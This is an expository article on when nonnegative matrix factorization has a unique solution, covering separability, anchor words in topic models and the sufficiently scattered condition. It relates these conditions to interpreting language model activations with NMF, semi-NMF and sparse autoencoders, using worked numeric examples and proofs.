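# Uniqueness conditions from nonnegative matrix factorization and the interpretation of language model activations

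## Factorizing activations and the question of uniqueness

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) writes a table of nonnegative numbers as the product of two other nonnegative tables, usually much smaller. Chemists used it in the 1990s to work out which compounds a set of mixed samples contained, given only measurements at many wavelengths. It became widely known in 1999, when Lee and Seung ran it on photographs of faces and got back images of noses, eyes and ears. In *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) tie such results to the uniqueness of the factorization. If the data arose as such a product and only one pair of tables fits them, then NMF has recovered the original tables.

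Interpretability researchers now apply NMF and related methods to language models. They take a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and split them into concepts and the amount of each concept present. If many splits fit the activations equally well, the fit alone gives no reason to prefer one set of concepts over another.

### Activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the model's activations.

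The residual stream is a running list, or vector, h that passes through the whole stack. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both modules read the vector and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as

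h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP multiplies the vector h by a matrix K to produce a second, usually much longer vector, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies the result by a matrix V to return to the original length. Without constant terms, MLP(h) = Vσ(Kh). The entries of σ(Kh) are the activations of the MLP's inner neurons, and the MLP's output is the sum of the columns of V, each weighted by the corresponding neuron's activation.

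For factorization, the main difference between the MLP neurons and the residual stream is whether their axes have meaning in the computation. The neuron axes do, because σ acts on each neuron separately. No operation singles out an axis of the residual stream in this way, so one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have essentially the same model. But a rotation can give a nonnegative vector negative entries. A method that relies on nonnegativity therefore suits the MLP neurons better, but only if σ never returns a negative number. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition, but many current models use functions that do not.

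### One product, several methods

Suppose a researcher records one of these lists for n tokens and sets the lists side by side as columns. The result is the activation matrix X, with d rows, one per neuron or dimension. A factorization writes it as

X = WH,

where W has r columns and H has r rows. W is the dictionary, and each of its columns is a concept direction. H holds the codes: the entry in row k and column j is the amount of concept k in token j. Each token's activations are then a weighted sum of concept directions. With real data the equality holds only approximately, but the theory is easiest to follow in the exact case.

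In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factorize the MLP activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 in this way, with r between 100 and 400. Each column of their dictionary is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Multiplying it by V gives the direction that the group writes into the residual stream. The researchers use the codes to see which tokens a direction came from and label it accordingly. One direction in Llama 3.1 had its largest codes on forms of the word "resonate", and another on passages about carvings and ancient texts.

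Gillis (2017) points out in *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that several familiar methods use this same product with different constraints on W and H. In k-means clustering, each column of H has a single one and zeros elsewhere, so every token belongs to exactly one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the columns of W perpendicular and orders them by how much of the data's variation they explain. NMF allows no negative entries in W or H, so concepts can only add to one another and cannot cancel.

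Semi-nonnegative factorization (semi-NMF) keeps the codes nonnegative but lets the dictionary take either sign, so it also works on activations with negative entries. Shafran and colleagues use it for this reason. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) does the same for models that handle both images and text, and adds a penalty on the codes so that each sample contains few concepts.

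A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) uses a version for MLP layers in which the codes for an activation vector x are c = ReLU(Mx + b) and the reconstruction is Wc. The matrix M, the vector b and the dictionary W are learned. Standard training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of the codes, which pushes most codes to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns. As in semi-NMF, the codes are nonnegative and the dictionary can contain negative numbers. But an SAE computes every token's codes with the same learned formula, whereas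 semi-NMF can fit each token's codes separately.

An SAE's dictionary normally has several times more columns than the activations have dimensions. The reason is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap somewhat. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition predicts, but that can also happen in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own. The number of columns in a dictionary also doesn't establish how many concepts there are. When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP layers, many columns were never active on any token in the corpus.

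### Why a good fit is not enough

Without constraints, the product X = WH never has a single answer. Take any invertible r-by-r matrix Q. Since QQ⁻¹ is the identity matrix,

X = WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H).

The new dictionary WQ and the new codes Q⁻¹H reproduce X exactly as well as the old ones. Each new direction is a mixture of the old ones, and the new codes undo the mixing. If W held the true concepts, WQ would hold blends of them, and we could not tell which dictionary was which by measuring reconstruction error.

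Fu and colleagues illustrate the danger with topics extracted from 1,683 news articles. A method with no known guarantee of uniqueness spread words about the 1998 White House scandal across several of its five topics, while a method with such a guarantee produced five topics that are easy to tell apart. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison is more useful as an example of blended concepts than as a measure of how much the guarantee contributes.

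Constraints rule out some choices of Q, but NMF always allows the concepts to be reordered or rescaled, for example by doubling a direction and halving its amounts. Neither change affects the substance of the factorization. A factorization is therefore called unique, or identifiable, if every factorization allowed by the stated criterion is the same up to the order and scale of the concepts. Any other allowed pair then has the form WΠD and D⁻¹ΠᵀH, where Π is a permutation matrix, which reorders the concepts, and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which rescales them.

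Gillis showed in *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) that, when the rank of X (the number of independent directions in the data) equals r, the NMF is unique if and only if no Q beyond reordering and rescaling keeps both WQ and Q⁻¹H nonnegative. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) uses the fact that a nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse only if it merely reorders and rescales. Any other Q therefore has a negative entry in itself or in its inverse, so it must subtract part of one direction from another, or part of one concept's amounts from another's. Zeros matter so much in the theory because this subtraction can make them negative, which rules out Q, while large enough positive entries stay nonnegative.

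The restriction on rank matters. Laurberg and colleagues give a four-by-four matrix of rank three that has two different factorizations into four concepts, with no Q connecting them. Under superposition, r exceeds d and hence the rank of X, so ruling out every Q would not be enough to establish uniqueness.

### The cone picture

Donoho and Stodden described the problem geometrically in their 2003 paper *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* Each token is a point in d-dimensional space, and the cone of a dictionary is the set of all sums of nonnegative multiples of its columns. The cone must contain every data point because the codes are nonnegative, and it must lie inside the nonnegative region, where no coordinate is below zero, because the dictionary is nonnegative too. NMF therefore amounts to finding a cone with r edges that meets both conditions.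 If X has rank r, the factorization is unique exactly when there is only one such cone.

The smallest useful example has two neurons, two concepts and two tokens, with activations (2,1) and (1,2). At least three dictionaries fit these data exactly:

| Columns of W | Codes of token (2,1) | Codes of token (1,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| (3,1) and (1,3) | 5/8 and 1/8 | 1/8 and 5/8 |
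| (2,1) and (1,2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The top row uses the identity matrix as the dictionary, so each neuron is a concept. The bottom row uses the data themselves as the dictionary. The three rows give conflicting results for the token (2,1), which contains a good deal of the second concept in the top row, a little in the middle row, and none in the bottom row.

In the plane a cone is a wedge, and infinitely many wedges fit here. One edge can lie anywhere between the horizontal axis and the ray through (2,1), and the other anywhere between the vertical axis and the ray through (1,2). Donoho and Stodden describe a general construction of this kind for data with no zero entries, which adds the same small amount δ to every coordinate of each axis direction and so narrows the cone slightly. With two neurons this gives the directions (1+δ, δ) and (δ, 1+δ). Setting δ to 0, ½ and 1 produces the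 three dictionaries in the table, up to scale.

Adding two more tokens, with activations (1,0) and (0,1), leaves the identity as the only possible dictionary. These activations lie on the boundary of the nonnegative region, so the wedge has to reach both axes and cannot go beyond them. Algebraically, moving from the identity to the dictionary with columns (3,1) and (1,3) means taking those columns as Q. The token with activation (1,0) would then have codes 3/8 and −1/8, and the negative code rules out that dictionary.

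*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient test for the factorization to be unique when there are two concepts. Each column of W must have a positive entry where the other column has a zero, and the same must hold for the two rows of H. With the original two tokens and the identity dictionary, W passes, but H fails because it contains no zeros. The two added tokens supply the missing zeros because each contains only one concept. Having such a token for every concept is known as separability.

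Gillis works through a case with three concepts. Rescaling every column to sum to one reduces the cones to a flat slice, in which the data fill a hexagon, the nonnegative region is a larger hexagon around it, and a dictionary is a triangle between the two. If the inner hexagon is less than half the size of the outer one, infinitely many triangles fit. If it is exactly half the size, four fit. If it is larger, none fits, and an exact factorization needs more than three concepts. The alternatives can therefore be a few separate solutions rather than a continuous range, in which case small adjustments to one would not reveal the others.

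Zeros in X are not always necessary for uniqueness, either. Donoho and Stodden's narrowing construction uses as many concepts as there are neurons. With fewer concepts than neurons, the dictionary can be uniquely determined even when every entry of X is positive. Laurberg and colleagues give an example, a six-by-six matrix of rank three with no zero entries and a unique factorization.

### Uniqueness, computation and use

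Uniqueness depends on both the data and the criterion. As Fu and colleagues stress, the same data can have one answer under one criterion and many under another. The four tokens above have a unique NMF, but a wider wedge also fits them if the dictionary may contain negative numbers, as in semi-NMF. A strict enough criterion can make almost anything unique. PCA returns one answer, up to scale, whenever its components account for different amounts of variation, but it does so by forcing the directions to be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues note that the concepts in a model probably overlap and correlate, in which case PCA's single answer is wrong.

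Even when a factorization is unique, an algorithm may not find it. NMF is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Common algorithms start from an often random guess and alternate between improving W with H fixed and improving H with W fixed. Gillis explains that these algorithms generally guarantee only a stationary point, where small changes bring no immediate improvement, and that the most popular one does not guarantee even that.

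In practice, factorization can still recover the correct parts when the conditions for uniqueness fail. Donoho and Stodden built 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, and ran Lee and Seung's program on them. It recovered all 16 limb positions. The torso appears in every image, which breaks the conditions of their theorem, and it left faint traces in several of the recovered parts.

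Many practitioners run the algorithm from several random starting points and compare the results. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) describe this practice as a heuristic in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*. If the runs disagree, the data may have several equally good factorizations, or some runs may only have stopped at a poor one. Comparing how well the runs fit the data helps to distinguish the two cases. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of uniqueness than it looks, because an algorithm may favour one solution out of many.

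Even if a factorization is unique and an algorithm finds it correctly, it describes only X, so it doesn't establish whether the model uses those concepts in its later computation. An MLP usually has more inner neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so multiplying by V maps some nonzero combinations of neuron activations to zero. A concept direction like this could be a real pattern in the activations but have no effect on later computation.

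All exact factorizations reproduce the same X and hence the same model output, so reconstruction cannot distinguish between them, but interventions on a single concept can. Suppose a researcher deletes the second concept from the token (2,1). Under the identity dictionary, the activations become (2,0). Under the dictionary with columns (3,1) and (1,3), they become (15/8, 5/8). If the data serve as the dictionary, they do not change. The model may respond differently in each case.

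Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a concept direction removes the corresponding behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects only the concept it is labelled with. A direction might pass these checks without being unique, because a blend of two related concepts can also change a model's output in the expected way.

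## Pure examples, separability and anchor words

In the two-neuron example, the factorization became unique once each concept had a token of its own. More generally, separability means that every concept has a pure example, either a row of W or a column of H in which only that concept is nonzero. Donoho and Stodden named the condition and used it in the first uniqueness theorem for NMF.

### The first uniqueness theorem

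The theorem concerns collections of images showing a figure with P moving parts, each of which can take A positions. A part in one position counts as one concept, so r = A·P. In X = WH, each row is now a pixel and each column an image. Donoho and Stodden impose three conditions:

- Generative model: every image is a sum of nonnegative parts, each in some position.
- Separability: for each part in each position, there is a pixel that nothing else lights up. That pixel's row of W has a single nonzero entry.
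- Complete factorial sampling: the collection contains all Aᴾ combinations of positions.

In the cone picture, the generative model means that all the images lie in a cone whose r edges are the true parts. Separability rules out wider cones because each part has a pixel that belongs to it alone. If a mixture of the true parts uses a negative amount of one part, that part's pixel has a negative value, so the mixture lies outside the nonnegative region. Without such pixels, the other parts could offset the negative amount, and a wider cone might fit.

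The sampling condition is meant to rule out narrower cones. The true cone has r flat faces, one for each concept, and the images that lack a concept lie on that concept's face. A cone that shrinks away from a face no longer contains those images. If the figure raised both arms together in every image, NMF could not distinguish the two raised arms from a single object.

Donoho and Stodden prove the theorem by duality, which exchanges the faces and edges of a cone, but it can also be proved directly. Suppose X has rank r, each face of the true cone contains r − 1 linearly independent images, and another cone with r edges also fits the data. Because X has rank r, the new edges are combinations of the true parts, and separability ensures that they lie inside the true cone. An image on a face contains none of that face's concept. Nonnegative amounts sum to zero only if each is zero, so every new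 edge that contributes to the image must lie on the same face. Since the face contains r − 1 independent images, it must contain at least r − 1 new edges. It cannot contain all r, because the data would then have a lower rank.

Each of the r faces therefore contains all but one of the new edges. No new edge can lie on every face, because it would then contain no concepts. So each new edge lies on all faces but one, which means it contains a single concept and is one of the original edges.

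However, complete factorial sampling does not supply enough linearly independent images for this argument. Every image shows each limb in exactly one position, so the coefficients for that limb's positions always sum to one. With four limbs and four positions per limb, the data therefore have rank 13 rather than 16. The published proof assumes that certain averages of images each contain a single part, but these averages also contain the other limbs.

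The theorem's corollary, that every NMF with r concepts recovers the true parts, fails in a small case. Two limbs with two positions each give four images and four concepts, so the dictionary can consist of the four images instead of the true parts. The geometric argument still holds for data with r − 1 independent points on every face.

### The torso in every image

Donoho and Stodden's stick-figure images are 32 by 32 pixels. The torso takes up 12 pixels and each limb takes up six. The recovered limbs contain traces of the torso, which they call ghosts, and the theorem's conditions help to explain these traces.

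The torso satisfies separability because it has pixels that no limb uses, but it appears in every image. Each image contains exactly one position of the left arm, so adding the torso to all four left-arm positions reproduces every image exactly. So does adding it to the positions of another limb, or adding 30% of it to the positions of one limb and 70% to those of another. With 16 concepts, all of them needed for limb positions, the torso must be included in the limb concepts, and a perfect fit does not determine how it is divided among them.

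### How an anchor word exposes its topic

Separability became influential through topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics. Here each entry of X is the number of times a word (row) occurs in a document (column). Each column of W is a topic, with a weight for every word, and H gives the amount of each topic in each document. An anchor word has nonzero weight in only one topic. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) gives the example of "401k", an American retirement account. A document that contains this word is almost certainly at least partly about personal finance.

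An anchor word's counts vary only with its topic. Phelan and Campbell (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse*, put the anchor words in the top rows of the matrix. The top block of W is then a diagonal matrix Λ, and the remaining rows form a block Γ. The top block of X is ΛH, which is H with its rows rescaled. The rest of X is ΓH, so every other word's row is a nonnegative combination of the anchor rows.

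Suppose three documents contain 6, 2 and 2 units of baseball and 2, 2 and 6 units of politics, respectively. "Inning" belongs only to baseball and "senator" only to politics, while "win" and "record" belong to both.

| Word | Counts in the three documents | Counts divided by their total |
|---|---|---|
| inning | 6, 2, 2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| senator | 4, 4, 12 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| win | 8, 4, 8 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
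| record | 20, 8, 12 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |

An algorithm that sees only the counts can recover both topics as follows.

1. Divide each row by its total, as in the last column. Every row is now a weighted average of the anchor rows, so the anchors are the corners of the shape that the words form. With two topics this shape is a line segment.
2. Find the corners. Start with the point farthest from the origin. "Inning" and "senator" tie here, so pick "inning". Then take the point farthest from the line through the origin and "inning". The distances are about 0.51 for "senator", 0.26 for "win" and 0.13 for "record", so "senator" is the second anchor. With more topics, continue with the point farthest from the plane through the anchors found so far, and so on.
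3. Write every other row as a nonnegative combination of the anchor rows. "Win" is half "inning" and half "senator". "Record" is three quarters "inning" and one quarter "senator".
4. Multiply these shares by the words' total counts, and rescale each topic to sum to one. Baseball becomes 0.2 "inning", 0.2 "win" and 0.6 "record". Politics becomes 0.5 "senator", 0.25 "win" and 0.25 "record".

The second step works because an average of several points is never farther from the origin, or from a line or plane through it, than the farthest of them. Fu and colleagues call this procedure the successive projection algorithm, and note that an early mistake can affect all later choices.

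*A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) therefore adds a second pass, which chooses each anchor again by its distance from the span of the others. It also replaces the table of words and documents with a table of how often pairs of words occur together, because most documents are too short to give reliable word frequencies but a large collection gives reliable frequencies for pairs. The last step uses Bayes' rule to turn the probability of a topic given a word into the probability of a word given a topic.

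### Hard in general, tractable with anchors

The first proof that separability makes NMF tractable appeared a year earlier, in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011). The paper gives an exact algorithm for the general problem whose running time is polynomial for any fixed r, but the exponent grows faster than 2ʳ. It also shows that no algorithm can do much better than an exponent proportional to r, unless 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, is easier than computer scientists believe. If W has an anchor row for every concept, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the matrix and in r. The method finds the corners by using linear programming to check whether each row is an average of the others.

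The result tolerates limited noise. Scale the rows of X and H to sum to one, and let α be the smallest distance between any row of H and the averages of the other rows, measured by adding up absolute differences. If noise changes each row of X by less than ε, the guarantee holds when

20ε/α + 13ε < α.

Each row that the method selects then lies within 5ε/α + 3ε of a true row of H. In the four-word example, α is 0.8, so the guarantee covers errors of about 2% of each word's total. When topics are more similar, α is smaller, and the permitted noise shrinks roughly as α². The theorem also covers approximate anchors, which are words with very small weight in other topics, because that weight can count as noise.

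Anchors in W don't help if a concept's row of H is an average of other rows. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Novel Word Detection in Separable Topic Models* (2013) proves that two topic models with different anchor words can then produce identical data. The torso is such a concept because its amount is the same in every image. Its scaled row of H is therefore the average of the four left-arm rows, and a torso pixel looks like a pixel shared by all four left-arm positions. Linear programming would still find the 16 limb positions, since none of their rows is an average of the others. The farthest-point method would stop after choosing 13 rows, because all the remaining rows would lie in their span.

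### What each factor has to satisfy

The anchor algorithm requires separability in only one factor, but its answer is unique only among factorizations that have anchors. The four-word example has other nonnegative factorizations. For instance, we can subtract a third of the politics row of H from the baseball row, which becomes 16/3, 4/3 and 0, and raise each word's weight on politics by a third of its weight on baseball to compensate. All entries are still nonnegative and the fit is still exact, but "inning" now has weight 1 on baseball and 1/3 on politics, so baseball no longer has an anchor word.

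If H is separable, the same algorithm applies with rows and columns exchanged. The corners are then columns of X, and they give the dictionary directly. The two versions can return different dictionaries for the same data. For the tokens (2,1) and (1,2) from the earlier example, the dictionary is the identity if we assume that each concept has its own neuron, and the data themselves if we assume that each concept has its own token. Both fit exactly, so the success of either algorithm is not evidence against the other assumption.

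For plain NMF to be unique, the factor without the anchors also needs enough zeros. For example, suppose three neurons each represent one concept, and three tokens have activations (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). Each concept is missing from one token, but the factorization is not unique because the three activation vectors also work as a dictionary. If the tokens are instead (0,1,2), (0,2,1), (1,0,2), (2,0,1), (1,2,0) and (2,1,0), each face of the cone contains two independent tokens, so the identity is the only possible dictionary, even though every token contains two concepts.

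| What holds | What follows |
|---|---|
| W has an anchor row for every concept, and the rows of H are linearly independent | Only one factorization has anchor rows, and the anchor algorithm finds it. Other nonnegative factorizations may exist. |
| H has a pure column for every concept, and the columns of W are linearly independent | Only one factorization has pure columns, and the same algorithm finds it on the transposed matrix. Other nonnegative factorizations may exist. |
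| W has an anchor row for every concept, and for each concept the columns of H without it include r − 1 independent ones | Plain NMF is unique. |

The condition in the last row is sufficient but not necessary, because a weaker condition on how widely the codes spread can replace exact anchors. Fu and colleagues point out that plain NMF can be unique only if both factors contain zeros.

### Whether real text has anchor words

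Early evidence for anchor words in real text was mostly informal. Arora and colleagues' 2011 paper cites a personal communication from David Blei, a co-inventor of a standard topic model, for the claim that fitted topic models usually have anchor words. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (2015) gives a mathematical reason to expect them. If topics are independent random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a common model for random proportions, they are almost certain to be approximately separable when the vocabulary is large enough relative to the number of topics. Real topics are not independent draws, though. A topic on elections and a topic on legislation share much of their vocabulary, so it is harder for either to have a word of its own.

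Arora and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2012 paper. They fitted 100 topics to New York Times articles and 100 to abstracts from the machine learning conference NIPS. They then generated artificial documents from these topics, so they knew which topics the algorithms should recover. Even with the exact table of word pairs, which corresponds to unlimited data, the anchor algorithms did not recover the topics perfectly. When the researchers gave every topic an artificial anchor word, as probable as the topic's most common word, the original algorithm's error fell to zero and the new algorithms' error fell close to zero. Nearly all of the remaining error therefore came from fitted topics that lacked exact anchor words.

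The method was still useful without exact anchors. On the real documents, the new algorithms ran much faster than Gibbs sampling, a standard method that does not assume anchors, and produced more coherent topics. But their topics shared more words with one another, and the algorithms predicted unseen documents slightly less well.

Bansal, Bhattacharyya and Kannan, in *A provable SVD-based algorithm for learning topics in dominant admixture corpus*, object to the requirement that an anchor word be frequent in its topic. In an early guarantee for the anchor method, the number of documents needed grows with the inverse sixth power of the anchor's probability within its topic, so halving that probability can require 64 times as many documents. But if "run" were the anchor for baseball with a probability of 0.1, a tenth of the words about baseball would have to be "run". They instead propose groups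 of catchwords, which are each more frequent in one topic than in any other and have a high combined frequency in that topic. They found such groups for 78% to 98% of topics in four collections.

They also counted nearly pure documents, in which one topic has about 95% or more of the weight. The share was 2.3% for NIPS papers, 5.1% for medical abstracts, 8.5% for New York Times articles and 39.5% for newsgroup posts. Only about 35 of the 1,500 NIPS papers were nearly pure, and the model had 50 topics, so at least 15 topics had no nearly pure document. The other collections had far more nearly pure documents than topics, but some topics could still have had none.

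Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*, treat the assumption as a statistical hypothesis. They look for a square table C of nonnegative weights that expresses each word's scaled row as a combination of all the words' rows. Each diagonal entry is the weight on a word's own row. The diagonal entries may not exceed one and must add up to r, and no other entry in a column may exceed the diagonal one. They prove that an exact factorization with anchor words exists if and only if such a table does. In the four-word example, "inning" and "senator" have diagonal entries of one, and the other words have zero. A suitable table always exists with two topics, but almost never existed for the random matrices they generated with more than two topics and more than four words.

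The paper applies the test to transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's policy meetings from 1987 to 2006. For discussions of the economy, with four topics, the test statistic was 0.494, below the critical value of 0.631, so the test did not reject the existence of anchors. For discussions of policy strategy, with five topics, the statistic was 0.640, above the critical value of 0.604, so the test rejected it.

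The rejection for the policy transcripts is the more informative result. With four topics and 150 words, the test rejected in only 3% of simulations without anchors, even though the simulated collections were much larger than the real one. The economic transcripts had four topics and 200 words, so the test would probably not have detected a lack of anchors there. With five topics and 150 words, as in the policy transcripts, it rejected in 94% of simulations without anchors and in none with them.

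Phelan and Campbell impose anchor words as a constraint, without claiming that they exist. They choose the anchors by successive projection and make all later conclusions conditional on that choice. They use the resulting topics to study regional differences in how reviewers describe Canadian beers. With the anchors fixed, the rest of the factorization is a convex problem, so repeated runs give the same answer. This stability comes from the constraint, so the runs would agree even if no word in the reviews belonged to only one topic. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues give an example in which wrongly imposing anchors leads to unstable estimates, misleading topics and a much poorer fit.

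*Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) replaces the anchor-word assumption with a milder condition. On two collections of news articles, its method compared well with earlier ones in topic coherence and in how accurately it grouped the documents.

### Anchor neurons and pure tokens

In an activation matrix, an anchor neuron is active for only one concept, so its row of W has a single nonzero entry. Its activations across all tokens are therefore proportional to the concept's row of H, which gives the amount of that concept on each token. The concept may share all its other neurons with other concepts.

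A pure token contains only one concept, so its column of H has a single nonzero entry, and its activation vector is a positive multiple of the concept's direction. Remote sensing researchers used the same idea before Donoho and Stodden's theorem to look for pixels in satellite images that showed a single material.

Every concept can have an anchor neuron only if there are at least as many neurons as concepts, and in superposition there are fewer. The number of neurons does not limit pure tokens in this way. Pure tokens also do not depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the residual stream changes W but not H. A pure token therefore stays pure after a rotation, while an anchor neuron generally stops being an anchor.

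Also, if some component is present in every token, as the torso is in every image, then no other concept can have a pure token. A single token may carry information about its spelling, its grammatical role and the subject of the passage, and if each of these counts as a concept, the token is not pure.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly cannot establish that it is an anchor. They may all concern baseball even if the neuron also responds weakly to many other concepts, and separability depends on those weak responses too. An anchor algorithm returns r rows or columns whether or not any of them is pure, so a researcher has to check how well the selected ones reconstruct all the others with nonnegative weights. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues' exact criterion applies to any nonnegative matrix, including activations, but their statistical test assumes word counts and would need a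 different noise model for activations.

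## The sufficiently scattered condition

The sufficiently scattered condition still requires codes on every face of the nonnegative region, where one concept is absent. It does not require pure examples, which lie on the region's edges and contain only one concept.

### A round cone inside the nonnegative region

Let cone(H) be the set of all sums of nonnegative multiples of the columns of H, and let C be the set of all nonnegative x with

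sum(x) ≥ √(r−1) · ‖x‖,

where sum(x) adds up the entries of x and ‖x‖ is its length. H is sufficiently scattered if it meets two conditions:

1. cone(H) contains C.
2. If an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection) turns the nonnegative region into a cone that contains cone(H), then Q only reorders the concepts.

The inequality holds when x mixes the concepts fairly evenly, because among vectors with the same sum the most even one is the shortest. With three concepts, √(r−1) is about 1.41. The vector (1,1,1) has a sum of 3, and 1.41 times its length is about 2.45, so it lies inside C. For (1,1,0) the two sides are equal, so it lies on the boundary. For (2,1,0) they are 3 and 3.16, so it lies outside, and the pure vector (1,0,0) lies further out. The first condition therefore requires that sums of the tokens' codes can produce every fairly even mixture, whereas separability requires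 that they can produce every mixture.

We can draw this for three concepts by rescaling each token's codes to sum to one. The codes become points in a triangle whose corners are the pure tokens, and C becomes the circle inscribed in the triangle. The first condition holds if the polygon spanned by the codes contains the circle. With more concepts, the triangle becomes a simplex, its higher-dimensional counterpart, and the circle becomes a ball.

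The condition requires zeros because the ball touches each face at its centre, and only tokens that lack a concept can combine to give a point on that concept's face. In the triangle, a single token at the touching point is not enough, because the polygon would have a corner there and cut into the circle. In general, each face needs r − 1 linearly independent tokens, so every concept must be absent from at least r − 1 tokens. The uniqueness result for anchor neurons requires the same number. The scattered condition also restricts where on the face those tokens lie, but it does not require anchors.

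The second condition is needed because C is round. If we rotate the nonnegative region about its central axis, the rotated copy still contains C, and codes that barely cover C might fit inside both regions. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) lists three slightly different versions of this condition from the literature. All of them exclude such rotated copies.

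With two concepts, √(r−1) is 1 and C is the whole nonnegative region, so the condition is the same as separability. With more concepts, it is weaker than separability. The ball fills about 60% of the triangle for three concepts, 30% of the simplex for four, and 0.06% for ten. But the ball always touches every face, so the condition still requires zeros.

### Uniqueness when both factors are scattered

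Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, proved the first uniqueness theorem that needs no pure examples in either factor. Suppose X = WH with both factors nonnegative and r equal to the rank of X. If H and the rows of W are both sufficiently scattered, then plain NMF is unique.

Fu and colleagues explain the theorem by considering how a matrix Q could change the two factors, since any other factorization has the form WQ and Q⁻¹H. If Q⁻¹ rotates the codes or spreads them outward, some codes get negative entries, because the codes already touch every face. If Q⁻¹ pulls the codes inward, Q pushes the rows of W outward, and some of those rows get negative entries.

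For the dictionary to meet this condition, every concept must have zero weight on at least r − 1 neurons. A dictionary in which each concept has even a slight weight on every neuron cannot meet it, however well the codes are scattered.

### The minimum-volume criterion

We can drop the demand on W by adding a rule for choosing among exact factorizations. The minimum-volume criterion is to

minimize det(WᵀW), subject to X = WH, H ≥ 0, and every row of H summing to one.

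The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the concept directions. The constraint on the rows of H fixes each concept's scale. Without this constraint, we could shrink the volume towards zero by shortening the directions and enlarging the codes.

In *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017) proved that the solution is unique and equals the true factorization if H is sufficiently scattered and X has rank r. The columns of W must be linearly independent, but they need not contain any zeros and can include negative numbers.

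The proof starts with a second pair of factors that also satisfies the constraints. Because X has rank r, this pair has codes AH and dictionary WA⁻¹ for some invertible matrix A.

1. Each row a of A defines a new concept, whose amount in a token with codes h is a·h. This is never negative for any token, so a·x is never negative for any x in cone(H), and therefore for any x in C.
2. Because C is round, this implies that ‖a‖ ≤ sum(a).
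3. The rows of H and of AH all sum to one, so sum(a) = 1. Every row of A therefore has length at most one. A box with such edges has volume at most one, so |det A| ≤ 1.
4. The new dictionary's determinant is det(WᵀW)/det(A)², so it is never smaller than the old one. It is equal only if the rows of A are perpendicular and have length one. A is then orthogonal, and the second condition leaves only reorderings.

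If W is also scattered and both dictionaries are nonnegative, nearly the same argument gives |det A⁻¹| ≤ 1. Then |det A| must be exactly one, so no volume criterion is needed. This is again the theorem of Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami.

The criterion came from remote sensing, where each pixel of a satellite image mixes a few materials in proportions that sum to one. The pixels therefore lie inside a simplex with the pure materials at its corners. In 1994 Craig proposed looking for the smallest simplex that encloses the pixels. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, proved conditions under which this works even if no pixel contains only one material. Another group published a parallel proof at about the same time.

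Both proofs assume that each token's codes sum to one. There is no reason to expect this of activations, since one token can have more concept content than another. Rescaling the columns of X can enforce it only if W is nonnegative. The 2017 version instead requires each concept's codes to sum to one across all tokens, which loses no generality because the scale of a concept is arbitrary.

Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos compared the three criteria on artificial data with 200 rows, 200 columns and five concepts, after setting 35% of the codes to zero at random. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered codes, averaged over 50 trials.

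| True dictionary | Plain NMF | Minimum volume, each token's codes sum to one | Minimum volume, each concept's codes sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative, with zeros | 0.00005 | about 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Nonnegative, without zeros | 0.015 | about 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
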